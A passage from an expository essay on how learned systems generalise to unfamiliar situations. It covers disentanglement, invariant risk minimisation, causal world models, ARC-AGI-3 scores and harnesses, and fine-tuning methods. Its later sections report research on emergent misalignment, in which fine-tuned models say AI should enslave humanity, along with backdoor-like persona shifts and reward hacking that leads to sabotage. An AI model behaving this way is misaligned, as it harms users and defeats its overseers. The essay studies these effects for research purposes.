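Even with unlimited images, a learner could not be sure of finding the intended factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for factors that vary independently. Suppose that the height of a mushroom's stem, h, and the width of its cap, w, vary independently and that each follows a standard bell curve after rescaling. Now define two other quantities:

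s = (h + w)/√2 and t = (h − w)/√2.

We can call s the mushroom's size and t its slenderness. Like h and w, they vary independently and each follows a standard bell curve. A world in which height and width determine each mushroom therefore produces the same mushrooms, in the same proportions, as one in which size and slenderness do. A code with one slot for h and one for w is disentangled in the first world but entangled in the second, where changing size alone alters both slots. The learner sees the same images in either world, so whatever code it learns is entangled in at least one of them.

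The theorem proves that infinitely many alternatives like s and t exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, whether or not they follow bell curves. Learning the true factors may still be possible in practice because, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, real data may have structure that leads some networks to them. But the network needs an inductive bias that suits the data, and nobody can confirm from the images alone that it has one.

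Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven collections of images. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. They could not reliably pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels for the true factors, and they did not find that more disentangled codes let a network learn later tasks from fewer examples.

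Labels can supply the missing information. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, assume that each label is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, and that the factors are independent and not normally distributed. If there are as many labelling tasks as factors, a network that predicts the labels while keeping the components of its representation independent recovers the factors, apart from their order and scale. Someone has to choose those tasks, and that choice draws on knowledge of which factors matter.

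Whether something is a new combination of familiar values also depends on the factors used to describe it. Suppose the forager has seen short narrow mushrooms, tall narrow ones and short wide ones. A tall wide mushroom combines a familiar height with a familiar width, but if he describes mushrooms by size and slenderness, it is larger than any he has seen.

### Tests on new combinations

Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using artificial images whose factors the researchers chose. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), for example, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues left some combinations of factors out of the training images, such as squares on the right-hand side of the picture, and then tested whether three classes of variational autoencoder could reconstruct them. The networks succeeded when only an isolated combination was missing, but not when a whole range was.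 More disentangled networks did no better, and neither did decoders that were given the true factors directly.

In a 2022 follow-up, Montero and colleagues found that the encoders failed too, giving unseen combinations the wrong codes. Where networks succeeded, either the training set had left out too little to make the test hard, or the factors controlled separate parts of the image. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) shows a typical mistake. When tested on new pairings of colour and shape, standard networks mostly reproduced the colour but often drew the shape that had gone with that colour in training. The paper reports that its disentangling method generalised to these images.

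*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader test of more than 2,000 models trained with 17 methods, some of which used labels for the factors. The models had to infer the factors in images with new combinations of factor values, values between those seen in training, or values outside that range, such as a large object after training on small and medium ones. All the methods struggled. But when only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the models could still infer the others fairly well.

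Results with robots are more favourable, though they depend on which part of the system has not been trained on similar data. Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, brings together two large studies. In the first, he and his colleagues trained encoders on images of a robot handling a cube, then trained simple predictors to read the factors from the codes. More disentangled codes led to better predictions for unfamiliar cubes when the encoder had been trained on such cubes and only the predictor had not. Disentanglement was much less predictive of performance when the cubes were new to the encoder as well. DARLA's success in the pink room fits this pattern.

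The second study used 240 representations to train more than 10,000 reinforcement-learning policies for reaching and pushing objects. Many policies were surprisingly robust, even on a real robot, but disentanglement was at best weakly related to how well they generalised. The performance of a simple predictor using the same representation under the new conditions was a better guide. Engineers can use this guide only if they have examples of the expected change.

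By 2025 the evidence was still mixed. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that disentanglement and success with new combinations do not always go together, although disentanglement has helped in some settings.

### How a network mixes factors that arrive separately

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed imperfect disentanglement as a possible explanation for such failures by giving networks the correct factors from the start. The networks had to draw a blurred spot at a position (x, y) in a square image, and received x and y through separate input units. The training images included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in one large region, such as the centre.

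When Liang and colleagues asked for a spot in the missing region, the networks drew several spots instead of one. The networks' later layers had mixed the two coordinates again, and the output resembled superimposed memorised images, some with the right x and others with the right y.

*On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) offers a possible reason. Once a network has learned to draw one distinction, it can often reuse parts of that computation for another. This reuse makes the training data easier to fit, but leaves few inputs for which the network produces a pair of answers not seen in training. Li blended pairs of pictures and trained networks to label both, with half of the possible pairs of labels appearing only in the test. In several common kinds of network, accuracy on the new pairs generally fell as the two outputs shared more layers.

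Liang and colleagues found two ways to improve the drawing networks. One was a design, with extra penalties, that made the network turn each coordinate into a simple pattern across the image before combining the patterns. The other was to train on images of single vertical or horizontal stripes, each showing only one coordinate. For an image N pixels wide, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, but only as N with stripes.

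After training on stripes alone, the networks drew a cross when given a pair of coordinates. This was reasonable, because single stripes do not show whether two coordinates together should produce a cross or a spot. To get spots, Liang and colleagues had to add some spots from other parts of the image to the training data. So even a network that keeps the factors apart needs examples of how to combine them.

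### When new combinations must come out right

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, worked out conditions that guarantee success. Their networks receive the position, shape, size and colour of two objects and must draw both, with one sometimes covering part of the other. Let z₁ and z₂ describe the two objects. The correct picture is

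f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)),

where φ₁ and φ₂ draw the objects separately and C combines the drawings.

The idea is easiest to see when C simply adds the two drawings. If a and a′ are two versions of the first object, and b and b′ are two versions of the second, then

f(a′, b′) = f(a′, b) + f(a, b′) − f(a, b).

Three known pictures therefore determine the fourth. For more complicated ways of combining objects, the proof has three main requirements:

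- Every version of each object in the test has appeared somewhere in training.
- The training pictures vary enough to reveal the whole of each object. If one object always hides the same part of another, no learner can know what is behind it.
- The network combines the objects in the same way as the process that produced the pictures.

If a network meets these conditions and some technical ones, and fits the training distribution perfectly, it is also correct on every new combination.

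In the main experiment, one object stayed at or near a standard form while the other varied. Wiedemer and colleagues compared a single large network with one that draws the objects separately and then combines them. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for pictures no more accurate than a constant average.

| Network and training pictures | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
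|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Separate drawings | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Separate drawings, with some positions missing from training | 0.954 | 0.895 |

When some positions were missing from training, the errors occurred exactly there. When the two objects were always so similar in training that one hid part of the other, R² on all combinations fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since another version violated the second condition and still reached an R² of 0.979.

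This is one of the better answers to Lehman and colleagues' claim. It states precisely what a network should do with unseen combinations, and proves when the network will do it, without any model of how the world changes over time. But the "first principles" include C, and the network receives the true factors as input. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) relaxes the second assumption by proving a similar guarantee for autoencoders that find the objects on their own, as long as the decoder has a suitable structure and the encoder remains consistent with it on new combinations. Both results are plausible for pictures, because we know roughly how objects combine in them.

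The forager is worse off, because he has seen both rings and spots but never one without the other. If the ring and the spots each added a fixed amount to the danger, he could work out how dangerous a mushroom with only spots is once he learned how dangerous one with only a ring is. But he has no reason to think that danger adds up in this way.

This assumption fails for the mushroom that is poisonous only with wine. Suppose the forager has often eaten the mushroom without wine and drunk wine without the mushroom, always without harm. If he adds the two effects, he will predict that the combination is harmless, when it is in fact poisonous. Even a perfectly disentangled representation, with one slot for the mushroom and one for the wine, would give him no sign of the danger.

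### A factor that never varied

A new combination at least consists of familiar values. A new factor is something that stayed the same throughout training and then changes, such as a frost that makes every mushroom deadly. One might argue that a learner could never learn to represent such a factor, because it leaves no trace in the data. In a β-VAE, encoding something that never changes would increase the penalty on information without improving the reconstruction of any image. More generally, data from frost-free days are compatible with any effect a frost might have.

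The argument is sound for a learner that has only its training data, but designers can also build in assumptions. A convolutional network applies the same operations across the whole image, so it may recognise an object in a place where no training image showed one. Scientists have also used regularities to predict things nobody had observed. Mendeleev predicted gallium and germanium from gaps in his periodic table, and in 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used a gap in a scheme based on symmetry to predict a particle that physicists observed two years later. But these gaps were in tables whose rows and columns people already knew, so the predictions resemble new combinations more than new factors.

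An agent could also add a slot later. Higgins, Amos and colleagues suggest that a representation might gain new parts as the agent encounters new aspects of the world. This would help the forager only after he had survived a frost or two.

Even if he had a variable for frost from the start, he could not learn from his training how to use it. Suppose he adds a term, c × frost, to his danger score for rings and spots. Frost has always been 0, so any value of c fits his experience equally well. If he prefers small weights, he will set c to 0 and eat mushrooms after a frost as readily as before.

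Ignoring a new factor is often right. When DARLA moved from simulation to the real robot arm, its camera picked up shadows and reflections that were missing from the simulation, and an agent would have been right to ignore them. The representation cannot distinguish harmless shadows from a deadly frost, because the difference lies in their effects.

### Looking for what stays the same

Causal approaches try to use that difference. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues propose to train on data from several environments and rely only on features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. A cow is still a cow on a beach, even if most photographs of cows show grass. Let Φ be a representation, v a classifier that uses it, and Rₑ the error in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

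min over Φ and v of Σ Rₑ(v∘Φ), where v must be the best classifier for Φ in every environment e.

If Φ includes grass, the best v for a set of photographs from farms will differ from the best v for a set from beaches. No single v can be best for both, so the learner must leave grass out.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested a practical approximation on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as low or high. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

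The method therefore scored about 17 points lower under familiar conditions in exchange for protection against a change in the meaning of colour. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely such a change is, which the data from the two environments do not determine.

IRM also needs environments that reveal which candidate feature has the more stable relation to the outcome. The forager's rings and spots have had the same relation to danger in every wood he has visited, so they look equally stable.

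Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that several environments may not be enough either. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others have a relation that changes between environments. In the simplest, linear case, IRM can fail if there are no more environments than changeable features. For example, suppose that in one wood spots indicate danger with a strength of 3 and smell with a strength of 1, and in a second wood the strengths are reversed. Each sign is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both woods, so it looks reliable. In a third wood, both signs could indicate safety instead.

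IRM succeeds in the linear case if it is trained on enough suitably different environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that in the non-linear case it can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data. This is a serious weakness, because IRM is meant for situations where the new data differ. In experiments, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM and its rivals across a collection of image tests.

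### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt examine whether an agent needs causal knowledge to be robust. They describe the world with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. They treat a change in the world as an intervention on the diagram's variables, such as fixing one of them or altering its values in a regular way. The other causal mechanisms stay the same.

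Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every such intervention, and under every random mixture of them, one can reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities from the agent's choices. This holds for almost all diagrams that meet their assumptions, and the reconstruction covers the variables that influence the utility. If the agent has small but nonzero regret, the reconstruction is approximate. In this sense, a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model, whatever the internal structure of its network.

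For example, suppose frost makes mushrooms deadly and also wilts their caps. A forager who thinks wilting causes the poison will correctly avoid the mushrooms after an ordinary frost. But if some caps wilt because hikers bruised them, he will leave safe mushrooms behind. A forager who chooses well in both cases must be treating frost as the cause of the poison and wilting as a sign of frost.

His choices can also reveal his probabilities, much as bets on an urn did. If a deadly mushroom is again as bad as a hundred missed meals, he should stop eating when the chance that a mushroom is deadly exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. Suppose the mushrooms are safe without a frost, and the chance of a frost rises slowly from zero. If he stops eating when that chance reaches 2%, he is acting as if a frost makes about half the mushrooms deadly, since half of 2% is 1%.

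Conversely, an agent that has the true causal model and the utility function can calculate the best policy for any of these interventions. This makes causal knowledge a much better candidate for a general principle than disentanglement, because it includes how factors affect one another as well as which factors there are.

But the theorem covers only interventions on variables already in the diagram, with the utility function unchanged. If somebody discovers that wine makes a mushroom poisonous, and the diagram has no variable for wine, the theorem does not apply. The agent's decision must also leave the other variables that matter unchanged. This holds for the forager, since eating a mushroom does not change whether it was poisonous, but not for the CoinRun agent, whose every move changes what it faces next.

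The theorem also requires good choices under an enormous range of interventions, so an agent that copes with a few changes of lighting or camera angle need not have a causal model. And it covers the policy the agent uses for each change, but not how the agent finds out which change has happened. The forager may know exactly what a frost does to mushrooms and still poison himself if one came overnight and melted before he woke.

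## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

The forager cannot learn how to treat frost because all his training took place in mild weather. The obvious remedy is more varied experience. Suppose he has foraged in ten thousand woods in every season, and has also read every field guide, poisoning report and folk tale about mushrooms. Very little would be new to him, and when something was, he would know how others had handled similar surprises. Large language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, have somewhat similar training, since their data include much of the public internet.

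### The argument from scale

A situation can be new in its details and still lie between familiar ones when we describe it more abstractly. Perhaps nobody has written about a purple mushroom with a square cap, but many people have written about unfamiliar food that might kill you and offers one meal at best. A network that represents the mushroom this way only has to interpolate between its training examples. With enough varied data, most surprises might fall between training examples in this way.

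Human text also records what people think someone should have done in strange circumstances, for example in court judgments, shipwreck inquiries and advice columns. Developers add further judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. From all these judgements, a model might learn a standard that nobody can write down, much as children learn grammar without being able to state its rules.

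If that works, it would hardly matter even if Lehman and colleagues are right that the desired generalisation is hard to derive from first principles. Text can supply facts that narrower data leave out. For example, an agent can't learn from American driving data which side of the road to use in Britain, but it can learn this from the Highway Code.

Lehman and colleagues concede that "a form of interpolation in a highly-abstracted space" may account for much of what language models do, and that many everyday uses need no special ability to deal with Knightian uncertainty. They add that the training data probably include Knight's work and will include their paper, so a model might learn something about unknown unknowns from these texts. They leave open how much that would help.

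Their main objection is that no collection of data can cover what billions of people will do next. Some of those people are looking for ways to break the model, and the model's own output changes the internet it will later encounter. When an unforeseen situation arises, every copy of a widely used model may fail in the same way at about the same time.

The reward model raises a harder problem because it learned from comparisons between particular answers and may misjudge an answer unlike any of them, even an excellent one. The language model therefore learns its standard from a model that has out-of-distribution cases of its own. More comparisons would make those cases rarer but would not show how the reward model judges the ones that remain.

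Lehman and colleagues also argue that we should expect models to be fragile because the mathematics behind their training assumes a closed world. This argument is less convincing, since training can produce abilities that its objective doesn't specify, and only experiments can show whether it has. In early 2025, the experiments seemed to support their conclusion. Language models invented references, were vulnerable to new kinds of attack and went off track in long tasks. Until shortly before, they had also failed at the ARC puzzles. These failures fitted the paper's view that a new kind of task with little support in the training data is in effect an unknown unknown for the model. The paper does warn that the failures of current models keep changing.

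### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its third test to be new to every system that takes it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two finished it.

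The designers avoided similarities to existing video games and checked the games against one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each separate solution took 400 lines, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would mean the games were too similar. Most of the mechanics in the private games do not appear in the public ones.

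The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, but they are still partly familiar because they rely on what people expect of the physical world: objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers chose games that suit the inductive bias people already have. A system that does well has acquired a similar bias, which it could plausibly have got from human text and images.

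Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If a fairly typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores

(h/a)²

for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating the human. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a system that finished only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score 6.7%.

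The best system at the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the scores first published, which were lower, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading at 0.37%. The foundation was then using a stricter standard, comparing systems with the second-best of ten human players. By either standard, systems with vast training data scored close to zero on games that untrained people finished in minutes, which looked like strong support for Lehman and colleagues.

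Later models scored higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes its actions back to the game. The table shows selected results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

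| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, so it can seem slow to learn if those notes leave out the reasons for its earlier decisions. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long histories instead of dropping them.

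The model is the same in both columns, so its training cannot explain the difference between them. The gap shows how much a score can depend on memory, which makes the earlier failures weaker evidence about generalisation than they first appeared. OpenAI had argued this in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six once it could keep its reasoning. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from The Decoder, reports that the same model scored 7.8% across the test in the official setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's.

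The Standard harness is still the better one for comparing models, because it treats them all alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase.

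Some harnesses raise scores in a way that would undermine the test. Researchers at Duke University wrote one using knowledge of a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. In the successful case, people had supplied the strategy. François Chollet, who designed the test, therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

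Astra also played efficiently. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

By November, other developers' models had reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the harness is the same. The list also includes Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 96.5% on the foundation's original puzzles but 2.55% on the games. So a model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar problem may do badly on another.

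These results are strong evidence against the view that models built on broad training data would remain helpless in new kinds of task. They provide less evidence about which behaviour we should want. Each game has fixed rules and a goal that its designers chose, and ARC Prize says that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. Mistakes in the games also do little harm. The best way to start an unfamiliar game is to press things and see what happens, but a forager who tested new mushrooms by eating them would soon die. The score includes no penalty from which an agent could learn when such experiments are dangerous.

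Results were less even in a test with simulated robots. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in November 2026 the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in rooms with changed layouts and lighting. All nine steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 71 points out of 100. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes.

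In a separate trial, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine still broke it at least once. Much of the trouble was probably the robot's grip rather than the models' idea of what to do. A different experiment, with real robot arms, supports this. Better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

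### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues give an example closer to everyday life, a driving policy trained on American roads and moved to Britain. They contrast it with people, who regularly manage the switch, though with some discomfort. The comparison is a little unfair to the policy, because an American who rents a car in London has almost certainly heard that the British drive on the left, and can follow the car in front.

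Wayve, a London company whose cars learn to drive largely from recorded driving, developed its system mainly on British roads and began testing in San Francisco in 2024. There the car had to keep right, handle four-way stops and learn that drivers may turn right at a red light. Wayve reported in 2025 that about 500 hours of American data, gathered over eight weeks, had brought the system to roughly its British standard. It later said that the system did better on its first drives in Germany, before any German training, than it had on its first drives in America.

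Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, took a more cautious approach to countries that drive on the left. In late 2024, it announced that local taxi drivers in Tokyo would first drive its cars by hand to map the streets. In October 2025, it announced a London service and again planned to begin with trained people behind the wheel.

Neither company tested a policy with no local data, as in the example, so these cases do not refute the doubt, but they do suggest that it matters less than it seemed to. Someone driving ten hours a day could record 500 hours in under two months. And if Wayve's account of Germany is right, experience of two countries makes a third easier, as the argument from scale would predict.

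But these are the companies' own accounts, and 500 hours reveal little about rare events. If a dangerous local situation comes up once in every 10,000 hours, 500 hours of driving have only about a 5% chance of including it. Local data can teach a car to keep left but still leave it unprepared for rare situations specific to British roads, and rare cases worried Lehman and colleagues most.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

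Broad training can also make generalisation harder to control. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they briefly trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice to users and statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions.

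A control experiment helps to explain why. Betley, Tan and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. After training on these examples, the model gave almost no malicious answers, so the code alone was not responsible. The result depended on what the examples implied about whoever was answering, since a person who secretly puts flaws in a stranger's program probably means harm in other ways too.

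The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", just as the CoinRun levels fit both "get the coin" and "run right". A network trained only on code could hardly have learned "harm the user", because it would have had no concept of a malicious person. Training on human text provides that concept, along with everything the text records about good conduct. It also gives the model many characters to draw on, and a few thousand examples can favour one that nobody intended.

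Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found stranger cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use bird names from a nineteenth-century book. In more than half of its answers to unrelated questions, the model then behaved as if it lived in that century, for instance naming the telegraph as an important recent invention. Modern bird names had no such effect. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless on its own, so a reviewer checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove, but the model took on Hitler's persona and became malicious more generally.

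The bird names do little to determine which generalisation is desirable. A museum that wanted a character from the 1830s and a birdwatching society that wanted old names in its catalogue could have supplied the same list, but only the museum would be pleased with the result.

### Choosing the generalisation directly

A designer who foresees such a spread can try to stop it during fine-tuning. The simplest way is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*. In the training examples, the designer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

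In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later used capitals but mostly answered in English. When a model was trained on the insecure code, adding an instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced its malicious answers to other questions, but it still learned to write the flawed code.

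A likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the example answer. If an ordinary model gives flawed code a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6, and training can reduce it by making the model more malicious in general. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 80%, the penalty is only 0.22, so training probably does little to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

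The method has also worked in more realistic training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the models cheated as much as before.

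Concept ablation fine-tuning works inside the network instead. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, h, and some directions in the space of such lists correspond to recognisable concepts. The method has these steps:

1. Use interpretability tools to find directions that may matter for the fine-tuning task.
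2. Look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and decide which directions stand for unwanted concepts.
3. During fine-tuning, remove those directions from the network's internal representation, so that it has to learn the task without them.

If v is an unwanted direction of length 1, the third step replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). When applied to the insecure code, the method cut malicious answers about tenfold, and the models still did well on the training task. It didn't require changes to the training data or examples of the questions the model would otherwise answer badly.

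That last feature makes it a real improvement on moving the coin, because the designer doesn't have to list the new situations. But someone still has to recognise the concept and know that it is unwanted. Inoculation prompting likewise requires the designer to suspect that the training data would teach a trait, and to put that trait into words. "Do not become malicious" is easy to think of now that experiments have shown the danger. Before them, few people preparing a set of programming examples would have thought to guard against it, and fewer still would have checked a list of birds for associations with the nineteenth century. Both methods can favour one generalisation over another only after someone has noticed that there is a choice to make.

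### What counts as new when nobody can see the data?

Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" covers nearly everything. A single frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game can take 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with more than 4,900 digits, so almost every possible frame is absent from any training set. The same is true of most paragraphs of text. To be useful, the term has to refer to new kinds of situation, and what counts as a new kind depends on how we describe the situations. For example, a tall, wide mushroom could be described as a new combination of height and width or as a record size.

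Researchers can at least agree on a description of a small training set and check it. Developers of the largest models generally do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of what it contained. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one example. The earlier ARC puzzles represent colours by numbers, and while solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although its instructions had not mentioned the code or named the test. The paper infers that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

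Training on similar puzzles can help a model on a test it has never seen. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, then repeat this millions of times. A private puzzle may then closely resemble several that the model has practised on, even though nobody outside the foundation has seen it. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not, so it made the private games unlike the public ones.

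The same doubt applies to the rapid progress on the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, and did not explain the improvement. The article compares this result with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

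Unless researchers decide what counts as new before running a test, people can explain away any result. A sceptic can say that a model succeeded because its training data must have covered the case, and an enthusiast can say that it failed because its data did not yet cover enough. The ARC Prize Foundation did decide beforehand, and later models succeeded on games it had kept private, which is good evidence that broad training can extend to unfamiliar rules. It is weaker evidence that the models would have succeeded if no developer had known that such games were coming. Chollet's standard depends on this, since it requires that the developers did not anticipate the problem either.

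Developers could help by letting outsiders search their training data. Investigators could then check whether a model had been trained on text about a particular mushroom, or on a particular type of game. They would still have to judge which other texts and games were similar enough to the new case to have prepared the model for it.

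## What changes when the world is modelled as unfolding in time?

Even a perfect search of a model's training data would cover only what people had recorded by the time training ended, so it could not find a mushroom that someone breeds the following spring. Lehman and colleagues wrote that the desired generalisation is hard to characterise from first principles without a notion of a larger world that evolves and generates new situations. This suggests that the task might become easier if time were part of the problem. Their main evidence is biological evolution, while other researchers have tried to build time into the mathematics.

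### Four ways to leave time out

Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning ignores time in four ways, even though an MDP already has steps. The most basic is that researchers usually assume an agent will work in the same world it trained in, and that this world will not change. Under that assumption, memorising the quirks of the training levels is not a fault, because the agent will meet the same quirks again.

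The usual objective also gives little weight to the distant future. The agent maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. If γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 0.004%. The agent would rather have a reward of 1 now than a reward of 23,000 at that distance. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

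Raising γ to 0.999 would preserve 37% of the weight, but would also make returns more variable and learning slower. Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step. Their theory often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, which is false if eating a mushroom can kill it.

Most algorithms also divide experience into episodes and treat each one as a fresh start. Suppose a delivery robot can save two seconds per trip by taking corners fast, which uses up a thousandth of its motor's life. Few trips end in a breakdown, so training rewards the habit, and after a thousand trips the motor fails.

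Finally, the training data usually don't record when each experience happened. Many algorithms learn from shuffled batches that mix an agent's early mistakes with its later successes, so the agent can't remember, as a person can, what kinds of mistake it used to make and how it stopped making them. A rare disaster may also have little effect on what the agent learns when it is one example among thousands, whereas a child learns from touching a hot stove once.

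Some of these omissions, though real, have little to do with unforeseen situations. A deadly mushroom kills a forager within days, and caring about the next thousand years would not help him know whether to eat it. The assumption of an unchanging world matters more, because it removes any reason to prepare for a new kind of mushroom.

### Many bets and a filter

Most machine learning follows a strategy that Lehman and colleagues call anticipate-and-train. Developers collect varied problems, add others they can imagine, train one policy on all of them and deploy it. The alternative is diversify-and-filter, in which a process maintains many different solutions, lets later events eliminate those that fail, and produces new variations on the rest. Lehman and colleagues think that evolution, science and market competition largely work this way.

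A thousand isolated villages might each have their own custom for unfamiliar mushrooms. Some eat anything that resembles a known kind, some eat nothing new, and some feed new kinds to a pig first. Over the centuries new mushrooms appear, and villages with bad customs die out. The remaining customs may be fairly good, although nobody derived them from a principle or listed the mushrooms in advance. If this kind of selection works in general, designers could obtain good behaviour in new situations without being able to state what it is.

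Lehman and colleagues credit evolution's robustness to four conditions that work together:

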